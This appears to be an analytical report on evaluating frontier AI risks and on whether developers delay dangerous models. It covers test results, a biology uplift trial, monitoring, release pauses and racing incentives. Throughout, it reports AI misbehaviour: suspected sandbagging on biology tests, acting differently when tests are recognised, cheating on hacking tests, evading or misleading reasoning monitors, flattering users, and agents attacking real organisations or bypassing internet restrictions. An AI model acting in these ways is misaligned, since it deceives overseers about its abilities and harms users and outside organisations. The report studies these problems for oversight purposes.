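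When two models are closer in capability, testers can disagree about whether the newer one is more dangerous. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own tests for its High threshold in biology. Among outside groups, Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and Irregular measured no improvement in cybersecurity. A reviewer who relied on only one group could conclude that the marginal risk was large, small or zero. Mowshowitz suspects that the model detected the biology tests and deliberately underperformed. The mixed results don't prove this, but testers increasingly have to consider the possibility.

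### Models that recognise tests

Models often reason in writing before they act, and the reasoning sometimes shows that they suspect a test. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, this suspicion appeared in 9.6% of Astra's responses and 2.8% of Sol's. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest effort setting. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence about the model's real tendencies, because Astra recognised so many tests and Apollo had only three days to test it. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

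A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Suppose it misbehaves at rate b when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of tests, then

observed rate = (1 − r) × b.

The model's true rate is twice what testers observe if it recognises half the tests, and ten times what they observe if it recognises 90%.

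By the same formula, if Sol recognised 2.8% of the coding tasks as tests, Astra would have to recognise about 55% for its true rate of misbehaviour to be as high as Sol's. Astra revealed a suspicion that it was being tested in only 9.6%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra's improvement on ordinary coding is therefore probably real, unless it recognises many tests without writing it down. That is hard to rule out because Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. An online post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that a badly behaved model could pass many of OpenAI's published tests even without faking good behaviour.

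A model that recognizes it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. AISI considers this the main limitation of its supply chain results, since Astra may have attacked partly because it had noticed that the internet was simulated. But in earlier incidents, according to OpenAI's card, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they went out of bounds.

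One such incident happened during AISI's own testing. AISI ran a single hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was not surprised, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled developers' safeguards. The incident still shows that models can attack real targets in a test, so reviewers can't dismiss the 29.2% just because the internet was simulated.

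Scores can also be misleading for simpler reasons. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in another AISI study tried to cheat on hacking tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. If nobody notices the cheating, the model appears to have a skill it lacks. AISI also found that models can do more when testers give them more computing power, so a tester with a small budget may underestimate what a rich attacker could achieve.

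### A laboratory trial with novices

Testing a model by itself can't measure uplift, which depends on what people manage to do with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

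Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but not AI, and the other 77 to a group that could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

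Because so few people completed the sequence, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62.

Suppose that 10 in 100 novices could complete some task with the internet alone. The best estimate is that 14 could with AI, but the interval runs from 7 to 26. A decision-maker who would tolerate a tripling of novices' success can be fairly confident that these models stayed within that limit, but can't tell if the limit is a 50% increase, because 15 in 100 is close to the middle of the interval. Hong and colleagues put the probability that the models helped novices at 85.5%, so the trial doesn't show that they were useless.

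The trial was less informative than planned because the work proved so hard. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. This is a reason for caution about other estimates of AI risk, many of which rely on expert judgement because nobody has run a trial.

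In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described AI as helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". That may be true of particular tasks, but the summary gives no estimate of how many non-experts would have succeeded without AI. Hong and colleagues' more cautious result is better evidence about uplift because their study had a comparison group.

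The trial's result applies to models that developers have since replaced. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and the paper came out six months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since later models, better tools or more skilled users could do more. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos demonstrate hand techniques better.

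### Benefits in benchmarks and in use

Developers usually describe a new model's benefits with benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut the price of input and output tokens by 20%, a benefit customers can be sure of. The comparison with the predecessor is sound, but the higher score doesn't show how much more work an accountant will finish or whether the accountant's clients will be better off.

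Comparisons of scores can also be uneven. OpenAI reported that its new Astra model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) noted that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113. A difference of nine tasks can move an average by a few points in either direction.

A large increase in activity can lead to a much smaller increase in useful results. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. A reviewer who measured the benefit by coding activity could report a gain six times as large as one who counted releases, and one who counted downloads might find little gain. Programmers still have to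 test the extra code and decide whether to release it, much as the maintainers who received Claude Mythos Preview's bug reports still had to fix the bugs.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* shows a similar gap among companies. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit is an imperfect measure of benefit, because competition can force firms to pass gains on to customers through lower prices, and new tools may take years to raise profits. The 37% figure would also stay the same if gains grew at firms already reporting an effect.

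A 30% increase in software releases would still be a large benefit if people used the software. However, both studies measured the effect of AI in general, not what a new model added beyond its predecessor. The studies give reviewers good reason to discount a developer's benchmark gains, but don't show by how much.

System cards don't fill this gap, because developers write them mainly to report on safety. The Astra card compares the new model with its predecessor on many kinds of harm and includes outside testers' findings and doubts. It also reports some benefits to users, such as fewer refusals of harmless requests, and scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health. These results are useful, but they don't measure what patients or programmers can do with Astra that they couldn't do with Sol.

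The imbalance is partly deliberate. Ziosi and colleagues explain that general risk management standards count opportunities as well as harms, while safety standards count only harms. They prefer safety standards for frontier AI because protecting human life comes first. But if a developer wants benefits to count in favour of a release, it should have outsiders measure them as carefully as they measure harms. Governments could help, as AISI has done with a pilot study of how much AI improves productivity on common workplace tasks.

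### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company had data from users before the release but still went ahead, and later regretted it. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how this had happened. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' vague doubt against good results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

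The user data measured whether people liked the answers, but people can like an answer that harms them. OpenAI had also begun training the model on ratings from ChatGPT users, and it thought this had weakened the training signals that limited flattery. The data could therefore look good partly because the model had learned to please users.

OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions two days after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since promised to let testers' qualitative concerns block a launch even when the numbers look good. One case can't show how often such concerns are right, and a company that acted on every vague doubt would delay many harmless models. But a few more days of testing would have done little harm, and the testers could have used the time to turn their doubt into something OpenAI could measure.

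### What monitoring after release can correct

OpenAI could correct the GPT-4o update quickly because users noticed the fault almost immediately and the company still had the previous version. Other harms are harder to detect or undo.

| Harm | Whether the developer is likely to notice | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery or bad advice to many users | Yes, often within days | Restore the previous model, though some people may already have acted on the advice |
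| An agent that exceeds its instructions | Often, if monitors check its actions | Stop the agent, but perhaps after it has leaked or deleted data |
| Fraud against people who don't use the model | Only if victims or investigators trace it to the model | Close accounts |
| A pandemic or an attack on a power grid | Possibly only once it has begun | Limit further misuse |
| Misuse of published weights | Rarely | Warn people and help defenders |

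Monitoring provides good evidence about common harms. If Astra handled a million coding tasks a day and misbehaved as often as it did in OpenAI's replays, monitors would flag about 630 of them. They would flag about 1,350 of Sol's, so OpenAI could confirm the difference within a day.

A year without a disaster provides very little evidence about how likely one is. In the earlier worked example, a model with a 1 in 200 monthly chance of causing a disaster has a 94% chance of going a whole year without one, and a model with a 1 in 1,000 monthly chance has a 99% chance. A developer that cites a quiet year as proof of safety would probably have had one even if its model were five times as likely to cause a disaster.

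Monitors can also become less effective as models improve. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. OpenAI says that if later models become harder to monitor at the same rate as Astra did, it could soon be much less confident of catching many kinds of misbehaviour. Monitors that also track a model's actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape, but OpenAI acknowledges that actions alone may not distinguish deliberate failure from an honest mistake.

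### Trials that would settle more

Reviewers lack evidence most of all about incremental benefit, meaning how much more good a new model does than its predecessor. A developer could collect this evidence cheaply during a limited release. Suppose 200 qualified organisations want early access to a new model that finds software flaws. The developer could randomly choose 100 to get it at once and leave the others with its predecessor for three months. An outside group would then count the serious flaws each half had fixed. Because the choice was random, a large difference between the halves would probably be due to the model. The organisations that wait would lose something, but a limited release makes some organisations wait anyway.

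This trial would also reveal common harms, such as agents exceeding their instructions. It couldn't show how much the model would help criminals, because the developer would have chosen users it trusted.

To measure what a new model adds over its predecessor, researchers would need to repeat the biology trial with current models and more people. One group could use the internet alone, another the internet and the predecessor, and a third the internet and the successor. By a standard calculation, each group would need roughly 250 to 300 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate that Hong and colleagues saw without AI. At 39 four-hour sessions per person, three groups of 250 would spend up to 117,000 hours in the laboratory. Detecting a smaller difference between the two models would take even more people.

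To avoid setting up a new trial for each treatment, medical researchers often run *platform trials*, which continue under one set of rules and add new treatments as they appear. AISI or a similar body could run a standing trial that added new AI models in the same way. The results would usually arrive too late to inform the release decision for the model tested. But after several models, researchers could check whether participants had more success in the laboratory with models that scored higher on quick tests. Reviewers would then know how much weight to give those tests when judging the next model.

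## Whether developers hold models back when it costs them

Finding a danger before release helps only if someone acts on it. At present the developer decides whether to act, usually after it has spent the money to build the model and while a rival is close behind. Transformer's *Going in blind* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other in February 2026. The case for leaving decisions with developers depends on whether they will hold back a model that seems dangerous, even if they fall behind a rival.

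### The test of GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve new models before either company released them to the public. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing search users in India before the board had approved it. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the trial had used GPT-4, then confirmed that a small trial had included results from an early version and that the board had approved it only afterwards.

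Waiting for approval would have delayed a trial of a search engine, a small sacrifice compared with those that developers faced in 2026. Outsiders could not have known about the trial for about 18 months. Even OpenAI's independent directors heard of it by chance. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. The safety board had no chance to refuse the trial because nobody had asked for its approval, and Microsoft already had the model.

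### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman was back four days later and that most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

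The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI and found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to it. Many people had assumed that the dispute was about safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't examine the evidence behind that finding.

If the finding is right, the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model, so the episode is poor evidence about how OpenAI treats one. It is better evidence about whether directors can enforce a decision that staff and investors oppose, because they had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman and he was still reinstated within a week.

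Safety oversight can also weaken when trust breaks down. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that on several occasions he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

The directors might have done better by trying to halt a release, which is a milder step than dismissing a popular chief executive. Employees who worried about the model might have supported a halt.

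### Promises that changed before they cost anything

A developer can also avoid having to hold a model back by changing its rules first. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had not kept the promise in full.

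Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated because a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It also said that the current policy listed the capabilities that would call for the fourth level. But the original promise also covered the tests that would give warning of those capabilities, and the new policy didn't include them. Both policies were public, but outsiders had to compare them to discover the change, because Anthropic didn't mention in its main list of revisions that it had dropped the promise.

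OpenAI dropped a larger commitment. In 2018 it pledged to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came closer to building artificial general intelligence, and to help that project instead. The pledge would typically have applied once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's 2026 principles don't mention stepping aside. Like Anthropic's promise to pause, the pledge disappeared before keeping it required a major sacrifice.

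### Models and training runs that companies held

Developers have also delayed models that they wanted to sell. As far as the public accounts go, each company made these decisions itself.

| Case | Who decided | Evidence | What the company gave up | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | A warning from safety staff about biological weapons | Almost a week | Press report months later |
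| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Its skill at exploiting software flaws | About four months of general sales | Company announcement in April |
| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's abilities in cybersecurity | Two weeks of one kind of training, and a longer delay to its largest run | Company announcement |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | OpenAI | An agent that got round internet restrictions | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Company announcement |
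| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Internal tests and researchers' concerns | A public release planned for October | Press report |
| A Muse model, 2026 | Meta | Safety and security concerns | A delay of unclear length | Remarks by Mark Zuckerberg |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Anthropic | Security and alignment below the standard it wanted | At least six weeks of training | Prospectus, then an essay by Amodei |

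Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a small example of a developer holding a model back under commercial pressure. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, and rivals were hurrying to launch their own models. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that he ordered more tests anyway and found the delay "painful". After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

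OpenAI's August pause came after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Another possible cause, according to Fortune (2026), is a letter in which Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others asked for help to build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry credited the letter for pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success but wanted the next one to come before a loss of control.

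The next pause, in September, also followed an incident. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's report attributed it to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions during training on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI has since written that the pause came at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit reported. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so the restrictions on that model lasted at most about eight weeks.

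OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company cancelling a planned release because of its own tests. The model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against such behaviour. Customers got the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to launch. It is unclear how far OpenAI had solved the earlier model's problem, and the replacement was in some ways harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra.

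The evidence on Meta is weaker. ETV Bharat reported in September that Zuckerberg cited the delay of a Muse model while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. A month earlier, Meta disclosed that a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a badly configured security test. The incident may have led to the delay, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

### Anthropic's training delay

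In November, Anthropic postponed the start of *pretraining*, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data, from that month to January. Outsiders seldom hear about this stage. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and align the model more closely with its developers' intentions. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead if rivals kept working.

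Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run models, to work on safety and related problems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that more than 100 others were following. The company has also begun to require that its most sensitive models be trained and run on tightly restricted computers. These changes are some evidence that Anthropic is using the delay for the purpose it gave.

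The pause was only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued, and that Amodei acknowledged they would make up for some of the lost time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the setbacks "costly delays". But Anthropic had updated its best models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so it had new products to sell during the pause.

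Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days for everyone, which is more than four times as long. Two weeks would give researchers some time to notice strange behaviour before the model could influence its successor, but it is much shorter than METR's largest review inside the company.

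*Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. The company also decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research, and the two can be hard to tell apart. If engineers use a new model to find faults in the training software, for example, fixing them may make the next model both safer and more capable.

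The same post cites better evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed it in its share prospectus on 26 October, saying it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to improve protection against theft. A company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus. METR's embedded team could provide stronger confirmation if Anthropic showed it the original schedule and the records of which research jobs used each new model.

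### The rise in Anthropic's shares

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company was worth around $1.3 trillion, so the rise added roughly $200 billion. Investors evidently didn't think the day's news as a whole was a disaster for the business, which may reassure managers considering a delay of a few weeks.

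The rise doesn't show that the delay made Anthropic more valuable. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about most of the delay. Tech Trenches reports that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its share indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that follow those indexes to buy the shares. The essay contained other commercial news. Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it had bought from other companies, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

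If the delay alone had lowered Anthropic's value by 3% and everything else had raised it by 19.5%, the result would be the same 15.9% rise (0.97 × 1.195 ≈ 1.159). To isolate the effect of the delay, an economist would have to subtract the movement of similar shares and the effects of the index purchases and the other news. Even then, the day's price change would reflect only what investors expected. If Anthropic loses customers to a faster rival in the spring, the loss will appear later.

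The share price also makes it harder to cite the delay as proof of restraint. Waiting had to be expensive for the delay to show that Anthropic will make a sacrifice for safety. If it was cheap or even profitable, the company deserves credit for a sensible decision, but the delay is weak evidence of what it would do when caution threatened its survival.

### Employees who doubt that some models can be released

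*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in late November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They described models far stronger than those on sale, and said some of these stronger models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy monitors. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

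Several sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to its training delay and said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

More than two dozen sources make it unlikely that one unhappy employee invented the dispute. But the companies employ thousands of people, and the most worried have the strongest reason to talk to a reporter, so the number of sources doesn't measure how common the doubts are. Business Standard later described the same concerns, but it relied on Mills's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

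One option under discussion is for developers to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. This would prevent misuse by customers, but the public would lose most of the direct benefit and still face the risk that a model escapes or corrupts its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The developer would give up sales revenue but wouldn't necessarily fall behind its competitors, because it could still use the models for research and to build stronger ones.

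### Why two cautious developers may both release

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. This can happen even if every developer would prefer a slower pace. Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model whose safeguards need three more months of work. The market is worth $10 billion. If both wait or both release now, they split it equally. If only one releases now, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each early release also costs both developers $1 billion in expectation, because it risks an accident that would bring stricter rules for the whole industry. The results, in billions of dollars, are as follows:

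| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| **A releases** | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B waits, A earns 7 by releasing and 5 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 3 by releasing and 1 by waiting. So A earns more by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both release and earn 3, although each would have earned 5 if both had waited. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, and that harm makes the result worse for the public than for the developers.

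In a paper that The Next Web dates to 5 June 2026, Anthropic repeated its argument against pausing alone. According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic said that a pause should involve leading developers in several countries and be verifiable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 four days after the paper.

OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. In the table, knowing wouldn't help by itself, because A should release even if it is certain that B will wait. Now suppose that a developer that releases early *alone* loses another $3 billion, since customers and regulators blame it for breaking ranks. Its lone release then earns 4 instead of 7, so A prefers to wait if B waits and to release if B releases. If A thinks that B will wait with probability q, A expects

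5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from waiting,

4q + 3 × (1 − q) = 3 + q from releasing.

Waiting is better when q is above two-thirds. OpenAI's complaint is serious in this version, because two developers that both want to wait may still release if neither can see what the other is doing.

Visibility also matters when developers face each other again with every new model. In the original table, a developer that releases early gains an extra 2 once, but loses 2 in each later round if its rival finds out and stops waiting in response.

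OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity scores over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. Rivals can learn from the scores how capable its models are, but not how good its safeguards are. OpenAI could also publish the conditions it set for ending its September pause, and its rivals could do the same for their own pauses. In a September policy statement, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

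Governments could change the payoffs directly by fining developers for early releases. In the original table, a fine of more than $2 billion would make waiting the better choice, whatever the rival did. Amodei thinks only a law can secure wide compliance, and the table supports this view as long as the law applies to both developers.

Reputation can have the same effect as a fine. If waiting earned a developer a reputation for caution worth more than $2 billion in better recruits and loyal customers, the developer would wait even without a law. Amodei says he asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, however. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because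 they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which could lead its rivals to overestimate how much recruits care.

### Close calls that leave no public case

The public record is a biased sample of developers' decisions. A company that holds a model back can announce it and win praise, but one that releases a model over the objections of its safety staff has no reason to tell anyone if nothing goes wrong. The India test became public because a former employee talked about it, and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay became public because reporters asked.

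Let h be the true share of close calls in which developers hold the model back. Suppose that the public hears about a share a of those, and a share b of the close calls that end in release. The share of restraint in the public record is then

h × a ÷ (h × a + (1 − h) × b).

Suppose developers face ten close decisions about whether to release a model, and they hold back four and release six. If the public learns of all four delays but only one of the releases, developers will seem to have held back in four cases out of five, or 80%, when the true figure is 40%.

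The bias could also make developers look less restrained than they are. A developer may postpone a model for a week and never mention it, because the danger turned out to be imaginary or because investors dislike delays. If Bloomberg had not reported on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nobody would count it as an example of restraint. Leaks from worried employees may also make bad decisions easier to discover than good ones.

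The public may not learn of an AI accident for months. KTVU reports that Google revealed in September 2026, only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Developers can also miss their own accidents. Months after the first break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations.

### Two readings of the record

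Supporters of developer control can fairly say that these companies gave up things they wanted when no law required them to. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models while rivals kept theirs on the market, and cancelled a release planned for the following month. Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead. His best example is Mythos, which he said Anthropic held back from February to June, probably losing much of a lead of several months.

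Sceptics reply that the companies acted only after public embarrassment, and then only for weeks. That describes OpenAI in 2026 well, since it paused in August after the Hugging Face attack and in September after another escape. Mowshowitz, who accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, adds that circumstances outsiders can't easily see sometimes force a company to act. A developer whose agents have just attacked another company may need to pause simply to find out what happened.

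But the sceptics' account doesn't fit every case. Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos before the summer's scandals, and Mythos stayed off general sale for about four months. Anthropic earned some money by charging selected customers for access during part of that time, but it could have earned much more from a general release.

Developers do sometimes delay a valuable model by weeks or a few months, and some do so without an accident to force them. But none of these cases shows a company permanently giving up a commercially important model while its rivals sold an equivalent. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but OpenAI soon had another Astra model to sell. The record therefore supports trusting developers with dangers they can fix quickly, but gives little support for trusting them with a danger that might take years to solve, which is the kind some of their own employees now describe.

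### Records that would show how developers behave

Outsiders could judge restraint much better if developers recorded each close decision before they knew the outcome. Developers would have to make an entry whenever a model might have reached a capability threshold, or whenever a member of the safety staff asked in writing for a delay. The entry would give the planned date of the release or training run, the staff's recommendation, and the company's forecast of what it would lose by waiting. The company would add its decision and reasons later.

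An outside body would have to hold a copy of the record, because a developer could otherwise leave out the cases that embarrassed it. METR's embedded team could do this at Anthropic, and a regulator could do it for every developer. The outside body would also need to compare the entries with emails, staff complaints and computing records, since managers could keep worries out of the record by telling staff to raise them only in conversation.

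Computing records would settle some disputes. They show when a large training run began, so an evaluator could check whether a promised pause took place and how much other work continued. For the 14-day wait, they could show which research jobs had used the new model. The evaluator would still have to judge whether each job was really for safety, but could publish the number of doubtful cases.

After six months, the outside body could publish much of this without helping criminals or competitors, including how many close calls each developer had, how many ended in a delay, how long the delays lasted and how much the company expected to lose. Readers could then see whether developers held models back less often when they expected to lose more. If they delayed most models when waiting was cheap and almost none when it was expensive, the case for leaving the decision with them would be weak.

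One year of records would not be enough to estimate how often developers hold models back. If they recorded 20 close calls in a year and held back 12 of those models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Estimating the rate for the decisions that cost developers the most money would take longer, because those are the rarest. Until such records exist, each announced delay adds one case that the developer chose to make public.
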